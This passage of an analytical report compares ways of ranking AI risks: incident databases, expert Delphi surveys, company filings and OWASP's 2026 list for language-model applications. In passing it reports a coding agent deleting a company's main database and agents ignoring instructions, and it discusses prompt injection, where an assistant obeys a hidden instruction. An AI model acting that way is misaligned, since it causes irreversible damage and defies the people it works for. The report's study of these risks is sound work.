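Once an incident is in a database, someone still has to classify it and rate its severity. In the pilot by the MIT AI Risk Repository, the two reviewers' severity ratings had a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.31. This statistic measures agreement by comparing the reviewers' disagreements with those expected by chance. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one.

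In this invented example, two reviewers rate ten incidents from 1 to 3. Each cell shows how many incidents received that pair of ratings.

| | Second reviewer: 1 | Second reviewer: 2 | Second reviewer: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| First reviewer: 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First reviewer: 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The reviewers agree on four incidents, differ by one level on five and differ by two levels on one. Their average squared gap is (5 × 1 + 1 × 4)/10 = 0.9. Pairing every rating from the first reviewer with every rating from the second gives the gap expected by chance, which is 1.3 here. So:

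kappa = 1 − 0.9/1.3 ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 0.31 therefore means that the squared disagreements were only 31% smaller than chance would produce. The pilot's figure covers 100 pairs of ratings, ten for each incident. Kappa can be low even when reviewers usually agree, if nearly all the ratings are the same. For example, if both reviewers marked most types of harm as absent, chance agreement would be high and a few differences would lower kappa sharply. Kappa was higher, at 0.56, for the risk level that each AI system would have under the EU's AI Act.

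Paeth and colleagues describe a classification of AI harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Its developers repeatedly refined the definitions and examples, which reduced disagreement among reviewers but did not eliminate it, partly because people draw on their own cultural and personal experience when deciding what counts as harm.

Automation doesn't remove the need for judgment either. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that an early version of MIT's tracker gave about 20% of incidents a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. In the 2026 pilot, several newer language models matched the reviewers' agreed severity ratings at least as well as the reviewers had first matched each other, but the reviewers' initial agreement was only 0.31. On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did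 worse than chance under the original instructions. The team then improved the instructions until the best model reached the human level, but tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the model may do less well on new ones.

People who classify incidents judge individual cases rather than whole risks, which is probably easier, but a ranking by incident count still depends on their opinions.

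### Why two databases give different orders

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a database of AI incidents from English and Chinese news. Their programs filtered 683 million records down to 264,776 reports of specific events, then merged these into 54,386 incidents, compared with fewer than 2,000 in the AI Incident Database. Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm account for 18.2% of the RiskNet incidents, and fraud and scams account for 11.8%.

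The order is reversed in the AI Incident Database. MIT's tracker, which sorts the database's entries into nearly the same categories, puts the vast majority of incidents involving malicious actors under fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. Atherton's roundup for February to April, which uses his own groupings, lists 22 scams and five cyberattacks or other hostile uses of AI. A company that set its priorities by incident count would prepare for different attackers depending on which database it used.

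The difference may come from the sources. A licensed collection of Chinese news supplied about two-thirds of the event reports in RiskNet, while the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC together supplied about 2%. Either Chinese outlets or the company that assembled the collection may have favored stories about military AI and hacking over stories about local scams.

Labelling could matter as much. Zhang and colleagues had two experts label 2,285 incidents and report a kappa of 0.74. This is hard to compare with MIT's lower figure of 0.31 because the labels were different and the experts started from a language model's suggestions, which could have made their answers more alike. The program that then labelled all 54,386 incidents scored 0.58 out of 1 for the detailed categories, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing labels. It could give an incident several labels, whereas MIT's pilot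 allowed only one per classification.

The number of incidents depends heavily on the rule for merging reports. When the researchers let a chain of similar articles count as one incident, a single incident contained more than 260,000 reports. They switched to a stricter rule that requires every report in a group to match every other. In a test with 351 known incidents, the stricter rule produced 476. An incident with 20 reports needs 190 matching pairs to stay together, so the rule is more likely to split events that get heavy coverage. This could inflate the counts for the categories that journalists cover most.

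The filter also misses incidents. In a test sample of 2,000 articles about AI, 193 described a specific incident, and the filter found 76% of them. Of the incidents in RiskNet, 16,197 come from a single article each. Some of these are probably fragments of larger events, but many would be missing if one editor had chosen a different story.

Zhang and colleagues say that their counts describe the available media and don't measure all AI harm, so the larger database isn't necessarily the better guide. As a check, one could apply the same labels to the English reports in both databases. That would rule out the Chinese sources and the labels as causes, so any remaining difference in order would have to come from the choice of outlets, the filtering or the merging.

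### What mandatory reporting can repair

A legal duty to report could overcome companies' reluctance and reduce the dependence on news. Wei and Heim found that by November 2025 only China, the EU, California and South Korea had adopted reporting requirements specific to general-purpose AI. Two of these laws and a US bill show how much depends on the threshold:

| Measure | Who reports | What triggers a report |
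|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Certain critical safety incidents, such as death or injury after a developer loses control of a model |
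| H.R. 9333 | Nobody unless it becomes law | The bill would define terms such as "hazard" and "safety incident" and create a path to federal reporting |

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, but the state's first anonymised summary of reports is not due until 2027. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems. H.R. 9333, introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026, starts with definitions and voluntary measures, according to McGregor. He wrote that month that the infrastructure to collect and share incident data on a large scale did not yet exist.

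These thresholds exclude most of the incidents in the public databases. In one case from Atherton's roundup, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's main database. In another, a deepfake of Elton John reportedly led an Ohio man to authorise $20,000 in charges. Neither would likely trigger a report under Article 73 or SB 53. A ranking based only on mandatory reports would leave out frequent, moderate losses even if their total was very large.

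It would also leave out most near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm and about 82% caused none. Industries often collect reports of near misses through voluntary systems. The best-known one, in US aviation, has brought NASA over two million reports since 1975. NASA doesn't regulate airlines and removes names from the reports, which the regulator generally can't use to punish people. But copying this design doesn't guarantee participation. Only 23 of about 800 US railway companies joined a similar system that NASA also runs.

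Mandatory reporting can work when the rules are clear. Wei and Heim describe a study by Kesari (2023), which found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by about 10%. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13% fewer consumer complaints about breaches. These results concern safety, and a law can make companies more careful without making their reports complete.

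According to *Few adverse events reported to state systems*, about 12% of harmful events in hospitals met state requirements for reporting, but hospitals reported only 1%. Most of the missing events had never entered the hospitals' own systems, so the main problem was that hospitals failed to identify them, not that they hid them. Similarly, a law that punishes companies for concealing AI incidents can't make them report incidents that nobody there noticed. To catch more incidents, a company would also have to check samples of its AI system's work and give users an easy way to complain.

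A mandate can make a ranking worse if it covers only some risks. In the earlier example, 1,000 cases of wrong advice produced 20 records and 100 robot crashes produced 50. A law that required companies to report every robot crash would raise the number of crash records to as many as 100 and leave wrong-advice records at 20. The crash data would be more complete, but the comparison between the two risks would be more misleading. A law that raised reporting of wrong advice to 40% would produce 400 records and put the two risks in the right order.

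McGregor recommends that governments start with AI security incidents, because they already have systems for sharing data about software flaws and would meet less political resistance. This is a sensible start, but it would raise the counts for attacks on AI systems and not those for bad advice or discrimination, so anyone comparing the categories would need to know when each reporting rule began. Most reporting rules also leave out exposure, or how much a system is used. Self-driving cars are a partial exception, because analysts can compare reported crashes with known mileage. To turn a count into a rate for most other AI systems, an analyst would need the number of uses from the companies and an estimate of the probability that an incident is reported.

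## Where do experts and incident databases disagree?

Expert rankings and incident databases differ most on fraud, power concentration and misaligned AI. Fraud is common in the databases but is not among the risks experts rank highest. Power concentration and misaligned AI worry experts but rarely appear in the databases. Part of the disagreement is about the risks themselves, and the rest arises because the rankings and the databases measure different things.

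### What developers and researchers mention

In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) sorted three collections of AI risks and incidents by the seven domains of the MIT taxonomy. For developers' views, they used 37,401 mentions of risks in model cards, the descriptions that accompany AI models on the sharing site Hugging Face. For researchers' views, they used 967 risks from an early version of the MIT repository. The third collection was the AI Incident Database, which contained 869 incidents as of January 2025.

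| Domain | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | About 40% with the next row | 27% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | (included above) | 24% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
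| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that both groups pay too little attention to malicious use and misinformation. For example, one developer's card for a video model lists the risk "outputs realistic faces", which is too vague to warn readers about deepfake scams. The conclusion is plausible for developers, who mostly test how a model behaves for its users, but Li and colleagues found that most incidents involving generative AI harmed people who had not been using the system.

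The developers' column and the incident column put the seven domains in almost the same order, with only malicious use and misinformation swapped, but their shares differ much more. The researchers' order is further from that of the incidents, mainly because researchers list so many socioeconomic harms.

The main weakness of the comparison is that mentioning a risk often is not the same as ranking it highly. A model card describes the limits of one model, so a developer who warns that a speech recogniser struggles with regional accents, and doesn't mention scams, may still think scams are the bigger problem.

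Many of the mentions are also copies. About 85% of the 64,116 cards with a risk section had nothing substantive in it, usually because the developer had left the template unfilled, and 96% of all risk sections were exact duplicates. Rao and colleagues found 2,863 distinct risks after removing repeats, but they used all 37,401 mentions for the comparison. They argue that the same risk can also recur in several research papers or news reports. However, the AI Incident Database groups reports about the same event, while a warning copied along with a popular model is counted again each time.

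The gap between researchers and incidents on malicious use is only five percentage points, and differences in classification may explain some of it. People classified the research risks, whereas a language model classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested the model on the 967 research risks, it put 32 of them (about 3%) under malicious use that people had put elsewhere. If the model treated incidents the same way, this could account for more than half of the gap, unless it also put a similar number of malicious-use incidents in other categories.

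### The Delphi ranking beside the incident record

The 2026 Delphi study provides a better comparison because its experts judged how severe each risk would be. It also used the MIT taxonomy, so its severity ranks can be compared with the incident shares that Rao and colleagues calculated. Where they give a share only for a whole domain, the table shows it as an upper limit.

| Risk | Severity rank among 24 risks | Share of incidents |
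|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Tied for 1st | Under 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | Tied for 1st | At most 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | Tied for 1st | About 1% at most |
| Power centralisation | 4th | At most 4% |
| False information | 5th | At most 13% |
| Misaligned AI | 6th or lower | Under 1% |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 6th or lower | 15% |
| Disinformation and influence | 6th or lower | 7% |
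| Loss of privacy | 6th or lower | 7% |
| AI security vulnerabilities | 6th or lower | 1% |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 20th | At most 2% |

The gap for fraud has probably widened since January 2025. MIT's incident tracker now covers 1,600 incidents from the same database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. The Initiative reports that fraud's share of incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell.

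The gap between the expert and incident rankings of weapons and cyberattacks depends on the database. In RiskNet, which draws heavily on Chinese news, this category outranks fraud, so anyone using RiskNet would conclude that the two rankings of it roughly match.

The tracker and the Delphi study both adapted their severity scales from Georgetown University's classification of AI harms, but their ratings are hard to compare because the tracker rates single incidents and the Delphi panel rated five years of harm. Suppose criminals run 1,000 scams that cost $200,000 each. On the Delphi scale, each scam is a level 2 loss, but together they cost $200 million, which is level 4. Averaging the severity of recorded scams would therefore make fraud look much milder than rating their combined harm, as the panel was asked to do.

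The tracker can also show which risks account for the incidents rated severe or catastrophic. That view is closer to the experts' question, but it leaves out moderate losses, however large their total.

### Four explanations for the largest gaps

Experts and databases may disagree about a risk because the experts have a blind spot or because the databases miss some harms more than others. The experts may also be thinking about the next five years, while the databases cover the past. Or they may be judging severity rather than the number of events, which is what the databases count. These explanations can all be partly true, and the best one differs from risk to risk.

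**Fraud.** The difference between frequency and severity explains part of this gap, since most scams hurt one person or company. It can't explain all of it, because the panel was supposed to consider five years of harm. One panelist estimated that AI financial scams already cost enough to count as a catastrophe. If the other experts had accepted that estimate, fraud should have ranked near the top on financial loss alone. They may have doubted it, or subtracted the fraud that would have happened without AI. They may also have made the mistake of not adding up many small losses.

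Reporting bias could also contribute to the disagreement, because scam victims often talk to the press and editors have searched for such cases. Investigators could settle much of this by taking a random sample of fraud cases from bank and police records, establishing how many depended on AI, and estimating the total loss. If the loss turned out far larger than fraud specialists had guessed, the experts would have underestimated the harm. If the specialists had guessed correctly and still ranked fraud low, they must have judged other harms to be worse.

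Only 6% of the risks the researchers mentioned concern misinformation, but the Delphi panel ranked false information fifth by severity. So a risk can get few mentions and still rank high, which weakens the claim that researchers overlook misinformation.

The category covers both a lawyer who files invented citations and a population that believes false claims about a vaccine. An incident database can easily record the lawyer's mistake but may never record the population's false belief. Researchers could ask the experts to rate these two kinds of harm separately. If the experts rated invented citations low and mass false beliefs high, severity and reporting bias would explain most of the gap.

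The panel gave power concentration an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, but this risk produces few reportable events. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with art. A database can record that an AI system violated an artist's copyright, but not that the work of human artists slowly loses value.

An expert could also believe that power is not very concentrated yet but soon will be. Researchers could distinguish reporting bias from a longer time horizon by measuring concentration directly, for example by tracking the largest few companies' share of the world's AI computing power. If that share has already risen sharply and people have lost income or influence as a result, the databases are missing a present harm. If it has barely moved, the experts are forecasting a future harm. Neither result would show whether 18% is correct.

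The study's figures imply about a 17% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI, while under 1% of incidents fall into this category. Some misalignment incidents may be filed under other categories. When a coding agent deletes a company's main database, for example, an editor can classify it as a lack of robustness or as a system acting against its user's goals, and news reports rarely contain enough detail to decide between them.

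Companies' logs would be more informative. If agents often ignore instructions in small ways that never reach the press, reporting bias explains much of the gap. If such behaviour is rare but becomes more common as models improve, the experts' longer time horizon is a better explanation. If it is rare and not increasing, the experts need another argument for their estimate. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues disagreed sharply about this risk, so a blind spot may affect only some of them.

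A single survey could test all four explanations by asking the same experts a series of questions that change one thing at a time:

| Question about each risk | What the answers would test |
|---|---|
| How many incidents from next year will the AI Incident Database contain? | Blind spots, once the real counts are known |
| How many will actually happen, including unreported ones? | Reporting bias, if the order changes |
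| How much harm will they do next year? | Frequency against severity, if the order changes again |
| How much harm will they do over five years? | Time horizon, if the order changes again |

For example, if experts ranked fraud first on the first two questions but lower on the third, it would mean they know scams are common but consider them less harmful than other failures. The second question measures only what experts believe about under-reporting. Researchers would need audits, such as checks of random samples of AI outputs, to test those beliefs.

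### What companies tell their investors

Companies see failures that journalists never hear about, so their warnings could in principle fill gaps in the databases. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) compared such warnings with incidents. US securities law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and companies can be liable for misleading statements.

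The researchers combined records from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents. They also collected 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Language models sorted the incidents and the warnings into the 24 MIT categories, and agreed closely with a human coder on samples of 100 of each. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the event. The researchers then checked whether any company involved had disclosed that type of risk:

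| Company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors, false answers and successful attacks on AI systems, but for only 2% of harms to society as a whole, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. Fraud fell in between, with 42% of incidents never matched by a warning. For power centralisation, which the Delphi panel ranked fourth by severity, 38 of 40 incidents had no matching warning.

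Disclosure has improved over time. The share of incidents with no warning before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies' own failures seem to have prompted little of this improvement. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of risk. Only 6% came within a year after an incident of the same type at that company. Most of the 972 (94%) came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies probably responded to the general discussion of AI, much as experts who read the news do.

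The warnings are also less informative than the 44.5% figure suggests. In a sample of 94 incidents that had a warning before and after, one of the two language models used as reviewers classified 43 of the warnings as describing the harm only in general terms. Alphabet, for example, says in its filings that its "evolving AI-related efforts may give rise to risks" such as inaccuracies. A company that lists enough general risks will match many incidents by chance. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year. With the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 54% of system failures, only slightly below the real figure of 62%.

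Companies reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Even when they had already disclosed the type of risk, they usually left the warning unchanged or revised it without adding anything about that risk.

These filings are poor evidence of what insiders believe. The law requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company can omit a serious harm to the public if it expects no fines, lawsuits or lost sales. An engineer at the same company might rank that harm first. That the filings omit power concentration is therefore not evidence against the Delphi panel's ranking. Model cards are similarly biased towards product failures, and both kinds of document are more useful for learning how a product can fail than for comparing that failure with harm to society. Confidential surveys of employees, or access to companies' logs, would be better sources.

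The sample also leaves out much of the industry. OpenAI, which was not in it, is linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, largely because the records often name no company that provided or deployed the system. That 43% is about twice the share that Rao and colleagues found. Scams have become more common in the records since January 2025, but about two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents come from the OECD monitor, so the change of source could explain as much of the difference.

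### Splitting and merging categories

All of these comparisons also depend on how the categories are defined. Rao and colleagues sorted the developers' risks a second time with an older taxonomy from Google DeepMind, which has no category for system failures. Many technical faults were then counted under representation and toxicity, so that category's share rose from 44% to over 62% even though the developers were no more worried about toxic content.

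Allmendinger and colleagues repeated their comparison with the seven broad MIT domains instead of the 24 subdomains. The share of harms to society with no matching warning fell from 98% to 58%, because a warning about inaccurate chatbot answers now counted as a warning about damage to public debate. The share for system failures stayed at 33%.

Merging categories can change the result of a vote in the same way. Disinformation and influence is closely related to loss of consensus reality. About 22% of the Delphi experts named each as a top concern, compared with 27% for weapons and cyberattacks. If the two related categories had been merged, the combined category would have come first unless more than about three-quarters of the experts who chose loss of consensus reality had also chosen disinformation.

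Probabilities have a further problem, which psychologists call partition dependence. People who divide probability among a list of options tend to start near an even split and adjust too little, so their answers depend on how many options the list contains. In an invented example, an expert is asked which risk will cause the largest AI-related loss next year. She really believes there is a 40% chance that it will be fraud and a 20% chance for each of three other risks, but her answers land halfway between her beliefs and an even split. The survey then splits fraud into three equally likely types:

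| | Fraud as one category | Fraud as three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 25% each | 16.7% each |
| Her answer for fraud | 32.5% | 15% for each type, 45% in total |
| Her answer for each other risk | 22.5% | 18.3% |

Splitting fraud into three types raises the total probability the expert assigns to it from 32.5% to 45%, although her beliefs haven't changed. It also moves fraud from the top of the list to the bottom, because each type is now ranked separately. In an incident count, splitting 150 fraud incidents into three groups of 50 would also lower fraud's rank, but the total would stay at 150.

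For each risk, the Delphi experts divided their points among five levels of severity. An even split would have put 20% on the catastrophic level. An expert who believed the chance of catastrophe was 2%, but whose answer fell halfway between that and an even split, would have written 11%, above the study's 10% reference level. This effect would inflate small probabilities and bring the estimates for different risks closer together, so it would distort the size of the estimates more than the ranking of the risks.

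Nobody has shown that this happened to the panel. Researchers could test it by giving half of a new panel the same five levels and the other half a version that splits the catastrophic level in two, for example at ten million deaths. If the second group gave the two catastrophic levels more points combined than the first group gave its single one, part of the estimated risk would come from how the scale is divided.

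## How have security lists combined votes with incident records?

Security specialists were ranking software flaws long before language models were in common use, and they have tried several ways of combining opinion with records. OWASP (2026) used a weighted average of opinion and records for its August 2026 list of risks to applications built on large language models. In its older list for web applications, OWASP fills most places with risks found in tests and two with risks chosen in a survey. Two other systems rely on records, and one of them makes predictions that researchers can check within a month.

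### The 2026 list for language models

Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP project, told ReversingLabs that the risks were purely theoretical when the group wrote its first list, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to affect the ranking. The project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. Using classifiers (programs that sort text), it found 6,639 with enough detail to categorize. OWASP then gave the practitioners' vote about 75% of the weight and the incident data about 25%.

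| Risk | What goes wrong | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text changes the model's behaviour in unintended ways | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | The application leaks private or confidential data | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | A model, dataset or software package from outside is compromised | 3 | 4 |
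| Data and model poisoning | Someone corrupts the data used to train or inform the model | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | Requests run up huge computing costs or block other users | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | People or programs act on a convincing wrong answer | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure | Users extract instructions or other text meant only for the model | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in document search expose or corrupt what the model reads | 8 | 9 |
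| Improper output handling | Other software runs or displays the model's output without checking it | 5 | 10 |

The vote and the data agreed closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's account of the list, describes sensitive information disclosure as the only full agreement and excessive agency as the clearest agreement, without explaining the difference. The choice of weights affects these two risks the least, because the average of two similar scores is about the same at any weighting.

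Excessive agency probably rose because companies now use AI differently. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that most applications were simple chat interfaces or single-step tools when OWASP created the list. By 2026, agents that could use tools and change files were normal. Both the voters and the people reporting incidents could see that change.

The vote and the incident data disagreed most about misinformation, which was near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident data. Misinformation rose from ninth to seventh between editions, but some of that rise may have come from voters changing their minds. Measuring the data's effect would require comparing the final list with the 2026 vote alone. The same is true of excessive agency's rise from sixth to third.

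A risk can fall in rank without shrinking. OWASP widened the definition of improper output handling in 2026, but the risk still fell five places. Advait Patel attributes the drop to the risks above it becoming more urgent.

### The reasons for 75% and 25%

The project leaders said they favoured the vote because they see the list as a consensus product and because they feared that one noisy year of incident data could wrongly override practitioners' collective judgment. They said that giving the data a quarter of the weight is enough to move a risk by a tier when the vote and the data differ widely, but not enough to rewrite the list.

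These are sensible reasons to give the vote more than half the weight, but they would support 65% or 85% about as well as 75%. OWASP had no record of outcomes to help it choose a figure.

The worry about noise is only partly justified. If a category holds 10% of 6,639 records, the standard error is about 0.4 percentage points, too little to move a risk from the top of the list to the bottom. But a year can also be unusual for reasons other than chance, for example if a research team spends months looking for one kind of flaw and publishes hundreds of examples. Using several years of data would reduce the effect of one unusual year, but it wouldn't correct a bias that recurs every year.

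The mix of sources could cause one such bias. Vulnerability databases list software flaws, which researchers often report before anyone has used them to cause harm. Under the OECD's definitions, such a flaw is usually a hazard, not an incident. Patel's view that the incident data reflect real harm therefore fits the AI-harm database better than the vulnerability databases.

Misinformation's share of the records depends heavily on the mix of databases, because a chatbot's false answer would rarely get an entry in a vulnerability database. Suppose misinformation makes up 40% of the records from the AI-harm database and none of the rest. If 1,000 of the 6,639 records came from the AI-harm database, misinformation would be 6% of the total. If 3,000 did, it would be 18%, even though the chance of a wrong answer would be the same.

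### How sensitive is the order to the weights?

The scores below are invented. Each risk gets a vote score and an incident score from 0 to 100, and the last three columns show the weighted average and the resulting rank.

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | 75% vote | 50% vote | 25% vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 5 | 76 (1st) | 53 (5th) | 29 (5th) |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 70 | 80 | 73 (2nd) | 75 (1st) | 78 (2nd) |
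| Excessive agency | 65 | 75 | 68 (3rd) | 70 (2nd) | 73 (3rd) |
| Supply chain | 60 | 50 | 58 (4th) | 55 (4th) | 53 (4th) |
| Misinformation | 20 | 100 | 40 (5th) | 60 (3rd) | 80 (1st) |

Prompt injection ranks first when the vote's weight is 75%. Information disclosure replaces it once the weight drops below about 71%, so a 70% weight would give the list a different top risk. Below about 29%, misinformation ranks first. Excessive agency is second or third at every weight.

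With a 75% weight on the vote, prompt injection ranks above another risk only if its lead in the vote is more than a third of its deficit in the incident data. In the example, it leads information disclosure by 30 points in the vote and trails by 75 in the data, so it ranks narrowly higher, since a third of 75 is 25. On the real list, it stayed first even though incident counts alone would have left it out of the top ten, which suggests it led the vote by a wide margin.

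That inference assumes OWASP averaged scores rather than ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, so its average rank would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk that came second in both the vote and the data would average 2 and finish ahead of prompt injection. Since information disclosure did about equally well in both and still finished second, OWASP probably didn't average ranks.

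The spread of the scores also matters. If voters rate every risk between 40 and 60 while the incident scores run from 0 to 100, the vote can separate two risks by at most 15 points (0.75 × 20), but the incident data can separate them by up to 25 (0.25 × 100). The incident data would have more influence than the vote despite having a third of its weight. Dawes avoided this problem by rescaling his student applicants' test scores and grades before adding them. Anyone who publishes a weighted list should publish both sets of scores, so that readers can see how close the result was.

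### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

If each incident was counted in only one category, a risk outside the top ten had at most one-eleventh of the 6,639 incidents, or 603.

Poor attribution probably explains part of this low count, because one attack can involve several entries on the list. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology site, describes a diagram in the OWASP document that arranges the ten risks in rings, with ways into a system on the outside, risks that make an attack worse in the middle, and final effects in the centre. A leak that began with a hidden instruction may therefore be counted only as a leak.

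Some of the 1,075 records that OWASP's classifiers could not sort might also be prompt injections. If all of them were, they would make up 14% of the 7,714 records, enough to guarantee prompt injection a place in the top ten. That is extremely unlikely, but a vague report is more likely to leave out how an attack began than what it did. Investigators could test this explanation by checking the original logs for a random sample of the leaks and harmful agent actions to see whether they contain an injected instruction.

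OWASP prefers to attribute the small number of recorded attacks to security teams' work, which it calls a "defense effect". But Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, and Invicti adds that hardly anyone defends against instructions hidden in images, audio or video. If defences are falling behind or don't exist, they can't explain why so few attacks are recorded.

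The two claims can both be true if teams mostly limit the damage. An assistant may obey a hidden instruction but have no permission to send files outside the company, so the injection succeeds and nobody has any harm to report. OWASP recommends restricting permissions in this way. If this explains the low count, company logs should show many attempts, some of them successful, but little damage, with more damage at companies that have weaker restrictions.

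If the logs showed few attempts even at poorly protected companies, the better explanation would be that criminals have easier methods, such as stolen passwords. The risk would then be smaller than practitioners believe, at least for now. The answer might also differ between a public chatbot and an agent that reads email from strangers.

It is also hard to see what incident count would be evidence against the vote if OWASP treats a high count as confirming that prompt injection is dangerous and a low count as showing that the defences are working. The defence argument would be more convincing if OWASP said in advance what evidence would change its mind. OWASP should also apply the same test to other risks that security teams work hard to prevent, such as compromised software from suppliers.

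Even if the defence explanation is right, it doesn't determine how a company should spend its security budget. The company needs to know how much harm injections would do without its current defences when deciding whether to keep them, and how much harm injections still do when deciding what to add.

Misinformation is the opposite case, since its failures can be frequent but do little harm. Invicti gives the example of an AI assistant reporting a nonexistent security flaw, which an engineer wastes three hours investigating. The voters could know that wrong answers are common and still be right to rank them low. But Invicti points out that agents now act on wrong answers, which can turn a false report into a damaging change to a live system. To check whether the low ranking is right, OWASP would need the losses from a sample of incidents in each category, not only the number of incidents.

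### Reserving places for the vote

OWASP's better-known list ranks the risks of web applications. For the 2025 edition, companies that test software contributed results from more than 2.8 million applications. OWASP chose eight of the ten categories from these data and two from a survey of practitioners.

OWASP calculates the share of tested applications that have each type of flaw at least once. Each application counts only once per type, so a scanner that finds the same mistake on 4,000 pages of one website doesn't raise the ranking. Broken access control, a group of flaws that let people see or do things they shouldn't be able to, came first on the list. On average, each type of flaw in the group appeared in 3.73% of the applications tested.

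The survey is included because tests always lag behind new kinds of flaws. Researchers have to discover a flaw and learn how to test for it, and then testing companies have to build the test into their tools, which can take years. For example, half of the survey's respondents ranked software supply chain failures first, but these had the fewest occurrences in the test data, which OWASP attributes to the difficulty of testing for them. The known flaws in the category had the highest average scores for ease of exploitation and impact, so there was some evidence for the respondents' view. The category came third on the final list.

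With reserved places, a risk that tests can't detect can make the list by doing well in the survey alone. In a weighted average, its low count would lower its rank, whatever the reason for that count. If OWASP had reserved places in its list for language models, prompt injection would probably have taken one, while misinformation would have qualified on the data, and readers could have seen that the two were listed for different reasons.

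But the design mainly determines which risks get onto the list. It provides no common scale for deciding whether a risk chosen by survey should rank third or ninth, and there is no obvious reason to reserve two places rather than one or four. The 2.8 million applications are not a random sample either, since companies that pay for security testing may write safer software than those that don't. Finding a flaw in a test does not show whether criminals will use it.

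### Multiplying frequency by severity

The MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, uses a formula with no vote at all for its CWE Top 25. CWE stands for Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of the types of mistake that make software vulnerable. For the 2025 edition, MITRE used 39,080 vulnerability records from the previous year or so. It rescales the number of records for each weakness so that the rarest gets 0 and the most common gets 1, does the same for average severity, and multiplies the two:

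score = 100 × rescaled frequency × rescaled severity

In an invented example, the counts run from 0 to 4,000 and the average severities from 3 to 9. A weakness with 4,000 records and an average severity of 6 scores 100 × 1 × 0.5 = 50. One with 1,000 records and an average severity of 8.5 scores 100 × 0.25 × 0.92, or about 23. Under this formula, the weakness with the lowest average severity always scores zero, however common it is. If OWASP used the formula for language models and misinformation had the lowest average severity, misinformation would score zero even with thousands of recorded incidents.

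Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, ranked first in 2025 with a score of about 60. Operating system command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on the computer that hosts an application, ranked ninth with about 8. But only seven of the cross-site scripting flaws were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, compared with 20 for command injection. Someone who cared most about actual attacks would therefore rank command injection above cross-site scripting.

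MITRE has also published a smaller list based only on that catalogue. Its records are closer to what most people mean by an incident, but the counts are so low that a single record can change a weakness's rank. One more entry would raise the catalogue's cross-site scripting count by 14%, while one more ordinary vulnerability record would barely change the main list. The same trade-off applies to AI incident databases, where counting only cases of proven, serious harm makes each record more relevant but leaves too few to rank similar risks reliably.

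### Predictions that can be scored

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. A group at the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, runs it. A machine-learning model bases each estimate on facts about the flaw, such as its age, the software it affects and whether anyone has published code for exploiting it. Sensors on computer networks then detect attacks, which show whether the estimates were right. If EPSS gives 1,000 flaws a 10% chance each, attackers should try to exploit about 100 of them.

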